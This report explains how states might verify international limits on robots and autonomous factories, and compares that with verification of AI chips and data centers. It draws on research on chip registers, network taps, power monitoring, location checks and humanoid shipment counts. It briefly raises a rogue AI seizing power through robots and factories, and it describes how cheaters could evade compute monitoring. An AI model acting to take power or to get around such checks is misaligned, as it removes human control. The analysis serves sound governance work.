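# Verifying international limits on robots and autonomous factories, compared with limits on AI chips and data centers

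## What would a limit on robots restrict, and what counts as verifying it?

An international limit on robots would be an agreement among states to restrict how many robots they operate, how fast they build more, what the robots can do, or what they are used for. No such agreement exists. The idea comes from proposals for slowing the spread of powerful AI, which usually start with compute governance, the steering of AI by tracking and controlling the chips and data centers it runs on. Computing power alone cannot do physical work such as pouring concrete or assembling drones, so some of the proposals would also cap robots and automated factories. A state that keeps to either kind of limit will want to know whether its rivals do too. Verification is any process by which states assess whether others are keeping an agreement.

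### Why anyone proposes limits

The argument about factories comes mainly from Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), a research note by Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar, who call it rough. They argue that once AI can direct robots as well as people direct their own hands, robots can build the factories that build more robots. They expect a whole set of factories to reproduce together, each making parts for machines that make parts for other machines, rather than any single machine copying itself. They estimate, very tentatively, that the robot population would first double in about a year, compared with six years for the most recent doubling. A country that led in AI and robotics could then pull far ahead of everyone else economically and militarily. A hostile AI system could also take power sooner, because many of the ways it might do so depend on new physical infrastructure under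 its control. If robots kept doubling only every six years, rivals would have ample time to notice and catch up, and the case for a treaty would be much weaker.

Vermeer, Bonds and colleagues (2025), in *Averting a Robot Catastrophe*, a paper for the research institute RAND, start instead with robots operating in homes, streets and warehouses. They fear that an enemy state, a criminal group or a rogue AI system could exploit a flaw common to many robots to hijack them and turn them on the people around them. In their worst case, robots, self-driving vehicles and drones carry explosives to the oil and gas tanks around the ports of Los Angeles and Long Beach, while other hijacked vehicles block the highways to emergency services. They worry most about robots that combine free movement, dexterous hands and enough computing power on board to run artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning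 AI that can do any intellectual task a person can. A single software update or hack might be enough to make a fleet of these robots attack.

Vermeer and colleagues expect the benefits of robots to outweigh the risks in most settings, and they write about American regulation, not treaties. They also leave out a rival state building its own robots for war, which a treaty negotiator would probably ask about first. The hijacking argument therefore supports rules on what civilian robots can do, wherever the robots come from, but the case for restraining a rival's production has to rest on Davidson and Hadshar's argument.

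### Which machines count as robots

The word "robot" covers machines with little in common. Industrial arms are bolted to a factory floor and weld, lift or paint. Mobile robots range from warehouse carts to self-driving cars. Humanoids are shaped roughly like people so that they can use tools and buildings designed for people. Vermeer and colleagues include self-driving cars and flying drones in their robot totals, but a factory manager probably would not.

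A robot's shape is a poor guide to its danger. Perlo, Robey and colleagues (2025), in *Embodied AI*, sort machines by how they can act. Many industrial robots have a body but lack the autonomy and reasoning of newer AI systems, chatbots lack a body, and "embodied AI" combines a body with those abilities. A new controller could move an old robot arm from the first group to the last without changing how it looks. Davidson and Hadshar expect many of the early machines in the factory loop to be humanoids, because most equipment suits human workers, but they expect builders to drop the human shape later for efficiency. A cap on humanoids alone would then cover less of the loop over time.

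A limit also needs to define the types of plants involved. An autonomous factory runs with few or no workers on the production floor, whatever it makes. A robot-building line makes robots, whether people or other robots staff it. These categories overlap only in part, because a line staffed by people still adds to the robot fleet, and an autonomous factory may make only other goods, such as shampoo.

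### Four things a rule could restrict

A limit could restrict the number of robots, the growth of production, capability or use. The rules and figures below are illustrative and don't come from any actual proposal.

| What the rule restricts | A possible rule | A possible violation |
|---|---|---|
| Number | No state operates more than one million humanoids | A state declares 900,000 and keeps another 300,000 in army depots |
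| Growth of production | No state adds more than 10 percent a year to its capacity for making robots | A company turns a disused car plant into a robot-building line and tells nobody |
| Capability | No civilian robot combines legs, dexterous hands and onboard compute able to run AGI | A manufacturer ships humanoids with a stronger processor than the one on the certificate |
| Use | No plant builds robots without human workers on the line | A plant with a license to make washing machines puts its robots to assembling humanoids at night |

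To enforce the cap on numbers, inspectors need to count all of a state's robots. If they find 300,000 humanoids in a depot, they can't tell whether the state has exceeded the cap until they know how many it has elsewhere and whether its declared total already includes the 300,000.

To verify a limit on fleet growth, inspectors must check how many robots a state scraps as well as how many it builds. A state with a million robots that builds 200,000 in a year grows its fleet by 10 percent if it scraps 100,000 old ones, and by 20 percent if it scraps none. A limit on manufacturing capacity does not require inspectors to check scrapping, but they must find and measure idle production lines. Idle lines matter because a state could use them for a quick breakout, which means leaving a limit, openly or secretly, faster than others can respond.

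Verifying a limit on capability requires examining individual robots. Most of the restrictions that Vermeer and colleagues offer as examples are limits of this kind, and they vary a lot in how easily an outsider could check them. An inspector can check limits on speed, range of motion and torque with a test bench. A requirement that robots take software updates only by cable, at authorized charging stations, leaves some hardware to inspect. A ban on AGI in robot controllers, or on AGI writing or downloading those controllers without human authorization, concerns software, which an owner can change after an inspection. They also want designers to give a robot only the features its task requires. This recommendation is meant as a security measure, but it would also help inspectors, because a robot without hands can't do certain kinds of harm whatever software it runs, unless someone adds hands.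 Vermeer and colleagues expect some law-abiding manufacturers to follow the wording of a ban while evading its purpose.

Limits on use raise a different problem because robots are dual use. The same robot in the same building can serve a permitted purpose one day and a forbidden one the next, so evidence about its use has to cover a period of time. Vermeer and colleagues suggest banning weapons on civilian robots, setting keep-out zones around vulnerable sites, and possibly banning fully autonomous operations that make, assemble and deliver hazardous materials. For the factory loop, the use that matters most is building robots. Davidson and Hadshar think early autonomous robots may specialize in this because it would pay so well.

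There seems to be a trade-off between economic cost and ease of verification. A ban on robots building robots would directly target the feedback loop without restricting robots on farms or in hospitals, but outsiders would struggle to detect violations. A ban on whole classes of capable robots would be easier to verify, because inspectors could look for the robots themselves, but it would cost a great deal. Vermeer and colleagues find that few, if any, restrictions on combinations of capabilities would avoid hurting economic competitiveness.

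### From declaration to response

Verification usually begins with a declaration, a state's own report of its relevant sites, stocks and production. For robots, it might list every robot-building line, each line's yearly output and the size of each operator's fleet. A declaration is useful even when parts of it are false, because it commits the state to claims that others can test. If someone finds an unlisted line, the omission is itself a violation, and nobody has to prove what the line was for.

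Other states meanwhile watch from outside, which they can do without the observed state's permission. They look for signatures, the observable traces of an activity, such as heat, power demand, new buildings or truck traffic, and compare them with the declaration. This rarely establishes what happens inside a building, but it can help inspectors decide which buildings to ask about.

Inspectors then visit sites. In a routine inspection, they make a scheduled or randomly assigned visit to a declared site to test whether the declaration is accurate. In a challenge inspection, they visit any suspected site at short notice, at another state's demand, to find what the declaration left out. Vermeer and colleagues expect so many robots that they doubt domestic regulators, who can enter premises by law, could scale up audits and inspections to match. A foreign inspectorate would have fewer people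 and weaker rights of entry, so the doubt applies more strongly to a treaty.

After an inspection, someone has to decide whether there was a violation. A count that comes out 2,000 robots short could mean theft, sloppy bookkeeping, machines away for repair or a secret fleet, and the inspectors may not be able to tell which. Governments can give this decision to an international body or keep it for themselves. The response, if there is one, can range from a private question to sanctions or withdrawal from the treaty. The total time needed to detect a violation, agree that it is one and respond must be shorter than the time the violator needs to gain a decisive advantage. If a country's robot stock doubled every year, it could double between one yearly declaration and the next.

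### Missed violations and false accusations

Verification can fail by missing a violation or by accusing a state that has done nothing wrong, and reducing one error tends to increase the other. Suppose inspectors examine 1,000 plants, five of which are violating the limit. Their tests detect 80% of violators and wrongly flag 2% of compliant plants. They will find four of the five violators but also flag about 20 compliant plants, so five out of every six alarms will be false. Requiring stronger evidence before raising an alarm would reduce the number of false alarms, but more violators would escape detection. Follow-up visits can clear most of the wrongly flagged plants. A government that makes a public accusation before those visits may wreck an agreement that everyone was keeping.

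Inspectors can also confirm a declared robot-building line much more easily than they can rule out a hidden one, because they know where the declared line is but would have to search everywhere for a hidden one. Suppose a country has 10,000 plants that could house such a line, and inspectors visit 500 of them at random. If one plant hides a line, they have a 5 percent chance of visiting it. If 100 plants do, the chance that they visit at least one is above 99 percent. (Finding the line also requires recognizing it as forbidden, which is far from certain with robots.) Random visits are therefore good at catching widespread cheating but not a single large secret plant, which inspectors can find only with a lead from satellite images, trade records or an informant. Five hundred visits that find nothing are evidence that a state is complying but not proof, and a careful cheat would choose a building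 outside the 10,000.

### The diplomatic position in late 2026

As of early December 2026, no treaty limits robots or factories. In 2025, Perlo and colleagues described an "alarming policy vacuum" on the safety of embodied AI, both nationally and internationally. The only exception they named was a UN resolution opening discussions on lethal autonomous weapons. The only detailed robot cap is in a proposal called AI 2040.

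The talks on autonomous weapons are still the closest thing to international negotiations on limiting robots. In November 2026, the 128 parties to the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons met in Geneva and could not agree on a mandate to negotiate a legally binding ban, as Ziegler (2026) reports in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*. Most states favored a binding agreement, but countries that have the technology, including the United States and Russia, were reluctant, according to The New Indian Express' *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026). CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) attributes the weakened result to opposition from those big arms producers. The talks will continue, and it is undecided whether any future rules will be binding. Even a binding ban would probably have covered only what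 certain weapons can do and how armies use them, without limiting the size of robot fleets or the output of factories.

In September 2026 the United States and China set up a separate dialogue, which Washington calls the Super Intelligence Dialogue. It was to meet by November, according to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments as saying they will exchange views on risks and benefits and open a channel for reporting incidents. The quoted statements set no limits and provide for no inspections.

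Donald Trump and Xi Jinping then met in Shenzhen on November 19. The next day, US Treasury secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Bessent gave two slightly different versions of the promise. One covers "any military decisions", while the other says that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". He did not define "major". The promise limits how AI is used, and other states would have little to observe when a commander approves a strike. Bessent did not describe any way to check compliance. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, noted on November 28 that neither side had explained how the agreement would work.

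In the same week, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, including those that Chinese companies rent in data centers abroad. The United States can impose export controls like these without China's consent. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

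## How would limits on AI chips and data centers be verified?

Researchers have described in some detail how states could verify a limit on computing power, and their work provides a baseline for assessing a limit on robots. Nearly all of their schemes track the hardware. AI also needs data and algorithms, but computing power is easier to control because it comes in physical objects, as Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) point out in *Verification for International AI Governance*, a report led from the University of Oxford.

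### Why chips suit control

AI chips are processors specialized for training or running AI models, and very few companies can make them. Nvidia designs most of them, the Taiwanese company TSMC fabricates them, and TSMC relies on lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML sells. Huawei leads a smaller Chinese industry. Inspectors at a fairly small number of plants could therefore see nearly all new chips before they were shipped to buyers.

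The chips are also expensive, so owners tend to keep track of them even without a treaty. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), puts the price of 16 Nvidia H100s at about $500,000 in 2025, or roughly $31,000 each. Ordinary processors are a poor substitute, because AI chips far outperform them at AI work. But Harack and colleagues note that the best consumer graphics cards are nearly as capable as AI chips, so a treaty might have to cover them too or have their makers limit what they can do with AI.

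The strongest reason is that a developer needs thousands of chips working together. The size of a training run is usually measured by the number of arithmetic operations it takes. An H100 chip can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second (a one followed by 15 zeros) in a number format common in training, and a well-run job might get half of that. The times below are based on those two figures and the generous assumption that chips lose no efficiency when working together. An H100-equivalent is the computing power of one H100.

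| H100-equivalents | Time to reach 10²² operations | 10²⁴ operations | 10²⁶ operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 2 weeks | 4 years | 400 years |
| 5,000 | 1 hour | 5 days | 15 months |
| 100,000 | 3 minutes | 6 hours | 3 weeks |

Nobody can train a frontier model with a few chips in a basement, however long they take. It might be possible with 5,000 chips, but those would have cost over $150 million in 2025 and would need industrial power and cooling.

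### From the factory to the data center

Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, recommend both searching for secret data centers and tracking AI chips, but expect tracking chips to be more effective. Satellite images and power demand can reveal a large data center, but several small ones, which are harder to detect, can operate as one. The chip supply chain is narrow enough to monitor.

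Inspectors would start counting chips at the factory, recording the serial number of each finished chip. For chips that left the factory before the treaty, they would have to rely on each state's declaration. Scher and colleagues propose checking those declarations using sales records, power consumption, intelligence, whistleblowers and challenge inspections.

A register then lists every chip with its owner and address. Inspectors use it to draw up a material balance, which compares the number of chips produced with the number in stock, in use or scrapped. Suppose factories make 1,000,000 chips in a year. Inspectors find 960,000 of them in registered data centers and see proof that owners destroyed another 25,000. The 15,000 chips unaccounted for could finish a run of 10²⁴ operations in less than two days, so an error of 1.5 percent in the register is too large for some purposes.

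The next step is to gather the chips in declared data centers. MIRI's draft would forbid anyone from holding more than 16 H100-equivalents outside monitored facilities. It would also ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. Someone with 16 H100s could break the monitoring rule by passing 10²² operations in about two weeks, but would need about four years to pass 10²⁴.

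At the declared sites, inspectors count the chips and install cameras, mainly to make sure none leave. They could add portal monitoring, which means continuously checking everything that enters or leaves through fixed gates, as arms inspectors have done at missile plants. Harack and colleagues propose that both sides inspect all the relevant hardware and then monitor it constantly, so that nobody can rewire a rack between visits. They also advise states to build AI data centers away from military equipment, so that foreign inspectors are less likely to discover other secrets.

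None of this requires new technology. Scher and Thiergart think physical inspections to locate chips could begin immediately if states let inspectors in.

### Checking what the chips compute

A treaty that shut data centers down would need no further checks, but most proposals would allow some computing to continue, which is harder to verify. A rack of chips running a finished model to answer customers' questions (called inference) looks the same to a visitor as a rack training a forbidden model. The operator could show which it is doing by handing over all its code and data, but no company would give its models to a rival state, and no army would reveal what it asks its models.

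The proposed answer is to have the operator seal a record of everything and open small, random parts of it under controlled conditions. It could work like this:

1. Inspectors fit network taps, devices that copy the traffic on the cables between chips.
2. Each tap turns the traffic into a cryptographic commitment, a short string of characters calculated from the data. Nobody can work back from the string to the data, and nobody can alter the data later without producing a different string. The inspectors keep the strings and the operator keeps the data.
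3. The operator declares what each job was, for instance "this model answered these questions".
4. The inspectors pick some jobs at random. The operator sends the data for those jobs, encrypted, to a neutral data center that both states built and both guard.
5. Computers there check the data against the commitment, run the job again and compare the results. The inspectors learn whether the job matched its declaration and nothing else.

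Harack and colleagues describe two ways to produce the commitments. One uses "confidential computing", a security feature already present in some leading AI chips, and could spread quickly. The other uses new network hardware like the taps above. The hardware relies on mature technology, but nobody yet knows how much it would cost or how long it would take to install at scale. States could use both methods, so that a flaw in one would not make the whole system fail.

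Inspectors can catch a persistent cheat quite efficiently by re-running a random sample of declared jobs. If 1 percent of an operator's declared jobs are false and re-running a false job reliably exposes it, 300 random checks have a 95 percent chance of finding at least one. The assumption that re-runs are reliable is the weaker one, because different chips round numbers slightly differently. A re-run therefore rarely matches to the last digit, and inspectors have to allow a margin in which a clever operator might hide something.

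Sampling also can't detect a job that the operator never logged. To address this, Scher and Thiergart propose accounting for all the time the chips were available. A site with 10,000 chips has 7.2 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. If verified jobs account for 7 million of them, the other 200,000 would be enough for about 3.6 × 10²³ operations, roughly a third of a run that MIRI's draft would ban. The operator can then argue that the unexplained chip-hours are too few for a banned run, but three such months in a row would leave enough for one.

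Cruder checks can back this up without access to anyone's data. Scher and Thiergart favor a limit on bandwidth. Inspectors might allow 128 chips to exchange data quickly with each other but only slowly with anything outside the group. The slow connection would be enough for questions and answers, but training across many groups needs a much faster one. They think engineers could do this with minor changes to existing technology.

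Power consumption could also help identify forbidden work, though Scher and Thiergart doubted that it would if a determined state was trying to disguise that work. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) has since reported encouraging results. Kimpson clipped a sensor around a chip's power supply, recorded the current for 23.4 hours, and fitted a statistical model to permitted work only, which here meant inference and idling. The model flagged at least 99.9 percent of the time windows that contained training, including training disguised in five ways. When the chip alternated between declared inference and hidden training, the monitor detected all 188 episodes, with a median delay of three seconds.

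It also raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. One alarm is too few to establish a rate, but if it were typical, a site with 10,000 chips would produce about 27,000 false alarms a day. Inspectors would have to combine readings across many chips or require longer runs of suspicious current before acting. More seriously, if the operator secretly trains a model while inspectors are recording what permitted work looks like, the monitor can afterwards miss hidden training entirely.

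### How close this is to working

Harack and colleagues judge that states could not verify rules about data center computations today, but could after five years of serious effort. Some parts could come much sooner. They think engineers might design, build and install hardware outside the chips, such as network taps, after as little as several months of focused work. New security features inside the chips would take several years to reach a meaningful share of the world's stock, and they would create a trust problem of their own, since nobody can examine the whole structure of an advanced chip without destroying it. (Harack and colleagues are far gloomier about mobile devices such as weapons.)

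Other assessments are more optimistic. Scher and Thiergart think many agreements could likely be verified even if states needed verification very soon, although most of the methods they survey still require years of research. MIRI's draft goes further, and its authors believe it would be technically sufficient if states adopted it now.

The disagreement is mostly about how much access a state will grant. MIRI's draft gives inspectors ongoing physical access to the chips from the beginning, and Scher and Thiergart say that such access can often make up for missing technology. Harack and colleagues deliberately assume the opposite, that armies and intelligence agencies run secret work on the chips and a treaty has to cover that work without exposing it. Two governments frightened enough to let foreign inspectors examine the chips in person could start long before the five years were up, but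 MIRI concedes that the political will for this does not exist. The three works are not independent, since Aaron Scher is an author of all of them.

Researchers from both China and the West wrote *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), which the Safe AI Forum published on November 24. They examine how governments could turn broad goals into concrete claims that can be checked, and discuss three complementary approaches: oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based verification. They commit to much less than MIRI does. They offer no draft treaty, describe the mechanisms as varying in maturity, and say that finding arrangements both countries can accept will take more research, testing and consultation with officials and industry.

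Some of the testing has begun. Amodo, a hardware engineering firm, says in *AI Verification is needed for the US & China* that it is building a pilot that combines network taps with re-running sampled work on one rack of Nvidia H200 chips. Lucid Computing, a startup, operates racks of H100 servers on which a government-funded team tries to cheat the checks, and the team publishes its results even when the checks fail. A rack holds a few dozen chips at most, so these projects can show whether the methods work but reveal little about using them across hundreds of thousands of chips operated by a hostile state.

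The choice of what to verify affects how soon a treaty could start. David (in Somerville) (2026), a blogger who disclaims expertise, argues in *Recent work on AI workload verification* that a pause on training today would probably mean shutting data centers down, with inspectors and satellites to confirm it. Better verification tools would let the data centers turn back on. Lui (2026) explains in *Why we shouldn't go all-in for inference-only verification* that AI 2040, the proposal that contains the robot cap, would at first allow only inference from approved models and later allow verified training. Lui warns against putting most of the research effort into verifying inference alone. Checking that training stays within agreed limits is harder, but it would let some training continue, which might make an agreement easier to accept.

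Companies could also practice verification domestically. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, proposes that AI companies regularly report how much of their computing goes to research, safety work and customers, with outside auditors checking the reports. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, think the basic version of such reporting would fail if a company had a strong motive to cheat. They argue that extra measures could hold the error to about 6 percent even then. That would be accurate enough to show whether a company had broadly changed how it uses its computing, but not to rule out a single secret project, because 6 percent of a million H100-equivalents could complete 10²⁶ operations in less than six weeks.

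In July 2026, over 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies called on the US government to build the capacity to slow automated AI research through international coordination, according to the think tank IFP. IFP recommends that the government use its AI dialogue with China to prepare verification measures.

### Chips that nobody can find

A chip register depends on its opening count, which would be unreliable because nobody knows how many chips have been smuggled into China. On December 3, 2026, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, acknowledged to the Senate Banking Committee that smugglers are taking computers with Nvidia chips into China, as Mollman (2026) reports in *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*. *Tracking AI Chips*, a September 2026 report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), describes the diversion of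 chips to China and other unauthorized countries as indisputable, but its exact volume as unknown. China's government may not know the number either, since smugglers and their customers have good reason to hide from everyone. It could therefore declare a wrong number honestly, and American officials would find it hard to tell whether the error was deliberate.

Buyers can also use chips remotely from another country. In Hendrix's *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (2026), the committee's chairman, Tim Scott, refers to reports that Chinese developers work remotely on advanced American chips in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand. A register that lists only owners and addresses would not reveal this use, so it would have to list customers as well.

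Location checks are the main remedy under discussion. In the most common design, several servers at known places send signals to a chip and time its replies. Signals in optical fiber cover about 200 kilometers per millisecond, so if the round trip takes 10 milliseconds, the chip must be within about 1,000 kilometers of the server. An owner can delay a reply, but that only makes the chip seem farther away. The main danger is that someone steals the secret key the chip uses to sign its replies. Scher and Thiergart warn that someone who extracts the key could fake the chip's location, for example by leaving a cheap device in Singapore to answer for a chip in Shenzhen.

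CSET considers such signals, backed by physical inspections, the most feasible method and thinks regulators could introduce it at an acceptable cost. It expects the system to give investigators leads and make smuggling more expensive, but says the system's significant shortcomings have received too little attention.

American law doesn't yet require these checks. The Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, would require exporters to fit advanced chips with a mechanism that shows whether anyone has diverted them. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the version that a House committee passed in March 2026, which gives the Commerce Department up to a year after enactment to impose the requirement and accepts periodic audits as one of several options. Rehman, who has no legal background, fairly objects to the word "periodic" because an owner who can predict an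 audit can move the evidence beforehand. Congress is negotiating whether to put the bill into the annual defense act, and Rehman expected the final text in December.

Accounts conflict on whether the chip industry can comply. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Rep. Foster Chip-Tracking Mandates Were Feasible, Report Says* (2026) reports that Bill Foster, a cosponsor of the bill, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that they could meet the requirements. Nvidia did not respond to requests to confirm this.

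Nvidia will, on its own initiative, require certain cloud companies outside the United States to run Fleet Intelligence, a tool that verifies the identity and location of its chips for audits by the Commerce Department, according to IANS's *Nvidia tightens checks on overseas AI chips* (2026). In written testimony two days later, Huang said that no company alone can stop smuggling (*Statement of Jensen Huang*, 2026).

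A treaty would need more than Fleet Intelligence, which covers only Nvidia's chips and not Huawei's. China would also be very unlikely to accept it as proof of what American companies are doing, because it is an American company's product and reports to an American agency.

### Small sites and better algorithms

Splitting a training run among several sites makes it harder to find. If training is legal, companies will do it in a few huge data centers because that is cheapest. Scher and Thiergart expect that under a ban, a state that meant to cheat would spread the work over sites of perhaps 5,000 chips or fewer. Harack and colleagues also plan for training to be split up, and assume that it will lose very little efficiency across distant sites.

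The MIRI draft's limit of 16 chips is meant to address this threat, but inspectors would still have a lot to search for. A state could divide 5,000 hidden chips among 313 groups of up to 16. Each group would fit into two ordinary servers, and satellites couldn't detect it. Slow connections between the groups would slow the work, but nobody can be sure by how much in five years.

Better algorithms cause a slower but deeper problem, because they reduce the number of operations needed to reach a given level of ability. A threshold that covers every dangerous model in one year can miss some a few years later. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), by Anthropic's chief science officer, gives an indication of how far this has gone. It discloses that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026 took under 10²⁶ operations to train, including some that advanced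 the frontier. In a post quoted by Willison (2025), Wharton professor Ethan Mollick said Anthropic had told him that Claude Sonnet 3.7 was also below 10²⁶, but that future models would be much bigger.

Lawmakers have used 10²⁶ operations as a threshold. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which Trump later revoked, required companies to report training runs above it. A treaty with the same threshold would not have covered most of the Claude models of 2026. Based on the table, a hidden cluster of 10,000 H100-equivalents could complete a training run of 10²⁶ operations in under eight months.

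backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, calls this really bad news for most agreements that depend on verifying compute. The post singles out a plan to publish advances in algorithms on the assumption that inspectors would be monitoring every cluster large enough to exploit them. In a reply, Vladimir Nesov points out that "most" leaves room for exceptions, and that Anthropic's strongest models may well have used more. A state that wanted to copy a frontier model would also have to know how. Anthropic's figure includes the later stages of training, but presumably not the many experiments that went into finding the recipe.

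MIRI's threshold of 10²⁴ operations would still catch a model that took, say, 5 × 10²⁵, which is 50 times the threshold. That margin would shrink as algorithms improved. If the operations needed for a given ability fell by two-thirds each year, a model that takes 10²⁶ today would take 10²⁴ in a little over four years. Scher and colleagues allow for this by letting the parties change the thresholds and by restricting research on better algorithms. However, a lower threshold would bring more sites, including smaller ones, under inspection, and research on algorithms leaves much less for an inspector to find than a data center does. Scher and colleagues would rely on interviews and whistleblowers to detect that research.

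Some AI developers are considering a limit on the model itself. Kaplan was responding to OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, who had proposed that companies agree on limits based partly on pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text after the first stage of its training. Such a limit would remain useful as algorithms improve, because it measures the result of training rather than the number of operations used. Kaplan sees drawbacks in basing a limit on pretraining loss, and it does not measure what a model learns later, during reinforcement learning. Foreign inspectors would also find it harder to check than a count of chips, because they would have to run the model on an agreed text, presumably in a neutral data center of a kind that has not yet been built.

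## Can robots be counted the way chips can?

Robots are few enough to count. Factories worldwide installed just over 600,000 industrial robots in 2025, according to *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally*, the International Federation of Robotics' summary of its World Robotics 2026 report. Josh You estimates in *Broadcom TPU shipments doubled to 2M H100-equivalents* that Broadcom shipped about 800,000 of Google's TPU chips in the third quarter of 2026 alone. An inspectorate that could keep a register of chips could also keep one for this many robots. It would have more trouble deciding which machines to register and noticing when somebody builds one without declaring it.

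### Stocks and shipments

The federation estimates that 5 million industrial robots were working worldwide at the end of 2025, up 9 percent from a year earlier. China installed 354,000 robots in 2025, 59 percent of the world total. The United States came second with almost 38,500. The federation expects 655,000 installations worldwide in 2026 and 806,000 in 2029. China Daily (2025) reports that China had 2,027,000 working robots in 2024, so it probably had about 2.3 million by the end of 2025.

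The federation calculated the 5 million figure rather than counting machines in factories. It has traditionally added up past installations and assumed that each robot works for 12 years. The world stock was 4,664,000 at the end of 2024, according to China Daily. Adding 600,000 new robots would give about 5.26 million, but growth of 9 percent gives only 5.08 million, so the calculation must have removed about 180,000 robots as retired. Nobody observed those retirements. Factories installed roughly half a million robots between 2011 and 2013, and if most of them still work, the real stock is up to 10 percent larger than the official one. A treaty would therefore need a physical count before it could start.

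Humanoids are much rarer, and analysts disagree on how many there are. For 2025, the consultancy Omdia counted just over 13,000 shipped worldwide, according to Fortune (2026). Counterpoint Research's *Global Humanoid Robot Installations Reach 16,000 Units in 2025* puts installations at 16,000, and the research firm IDC counted 18,000. Omdia attributed about 5,100 shipments to AgiBot, 4,200 to Unitree and 1,000 to UBTECH, all Chinese makers, according to CGTN (2026). Two weeks later, CGTN (2026) reported Unitree's announcement that it had shipped more than 5,500. Tesla and Figure AI, the best-known American makers, each shipped a few hundred at most.

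The spread between shipment totals did not narrow in 2026. ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026) collected three different totals for the first half of the year, and Gasgoo's *IDC* (2026) gives a fourth. The figures for individual makers come from Gasgoo, TechNode's *Chinese makers accounted for more than 97% of global humanoid robot shipments* (2026) and Counterpoint Research's *Global humanoid robot shipments soar nearly 300 percent YoY in H1 2026* (2026). The makers' third-quarter figures are calculated from market shares in ПРАЙМ's *Поставки гуманоидных роботов в мире в третьем квартале превысили 16 тысяч* (2026).

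| Who counted, 2026 | World total | AgiBot | Unitree | UBTECH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smart Analytics Global, January–June | 19,100 | 8,400 | 5,900 | – |
| Counterpoint, January–June | over 22,000 | 9,700 | over 7,000 | about 1,000 |
| IDC, January–June | nearly 25,000 | over 8,600 | – | – |
| A Chinese industry alliance, January–June | over 30,000, Chinese makers only | – | – | – |
| Counterpoint, July–September | over 16,000 | about 4,600 | about 4,200 | about 3,200 |

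The highest count for the first half exceeds the lowest by more than 50 percent. IDC has a higher world total than Counterpoint but a lower figure for AgiBot, so the firms may be counting different things, rather than some simply finding more robots than others. Counterpoint's humanoid figures include AgiBot's wheeled G series, while Gasgoo's description of AgiBot's range lists the wheeled robot separately from the humanoids.

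AgiBot's declared output can be compared with outside figures. The company had built 20,000 humanoids by September 2026, according to Global Times' *Humanoid robot firms including AgiBot report rapid revenue growth* (2026). Adding IDC's figure of 5,200 for 2025 to Counterpoint's 9,700 and 4,600 for 2026 gives 19,500, and robots built before 2025 or still in the warehouse could easily explain the difference. The close match is only limited reassurance, because AgiBot cites Counterpoint for its own shipments and Counterpoint presumably got some of its information from AgiBot. An inspector would want the factory's build records.

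Outsiders don't know the number of AI chips any more precisely than the number of robots. Most estimates in *AI Chip Sales*, a database from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, could be too high or too low by a factor of about 1.5. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* puts the world's stock at more than 15 million H100-equivalents by January 2026. Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* estimates that the stock had been growing by a factor of about 3.3 a year since 2022.

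Inspectors with access could quickly improve on the chip estimates, because they would have few companies to visit. Five companies (Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei) design the large majority of the world's AI computing capacity. Epoch AI also finds that five cloud companies owned 71 percent of it at the end of 2025. Industrial robots, by contrast, are spread over many thousands of factories. Humanoid makers are about as concentrated as chip designers, but their customers include theme parks, shops and universities. Counterpoint estimates that five makers shipped 86 percent of all humanoids in the first half of 2026.

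Price doesn't explain the difference. IDC's figures for 2025 imply an average price of about $24,000 per humanoid, not far below the price of an H100, so an owner has about as much reason to keep track of a humanoid as of a chip.

### What counts as one robot?

AI chips have a common unit, the H100-equivalent. Epoch AI calls it an imperfect proxy, but it allows different chips to be compared. By this measure, Broadcom's 800,000 TPUs equaled 2 million H100s. Robots have no such unit, and they differ in size and use. Of the 5,200 humanoids that IDC credits to AgiBot in 2025, only 1,300 were full-size. Over 60 percent of the humanoids shipped in the first half of 2026 went to entertainment, research or the recording of training data. A treaty that counted every robot as one would count a child-sized entertainment robot the same as an industrial arm that lifts car doors.

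The classes also overlap. The usual international standard defines an industrial robot as a reprogrammable, multipurpose manipulator that moves along at least three axes. A five-axis milling machine is reprogrammable and has enough axes, but it isn't a robot because it only cuts, while an arm holding the same cutting tool is. An arm bolted to a warehouse cart makes a mobile robot, and a drone with a gripper can do some of the same fetching and carrying.

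The US Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which must approve most electronic devices before anyone can sell them in the United States, recently had to draw these lines in law. On July 28, 2026, it added foreign-made "advanced robotic devices" to its Covered List of equipment that threatens national security. Steptoe's *FCC Adds Advanced Robotic Devices to the Covered List*, a law firm's guide, sets out the definition. The device must:

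- move or navigate on the ground
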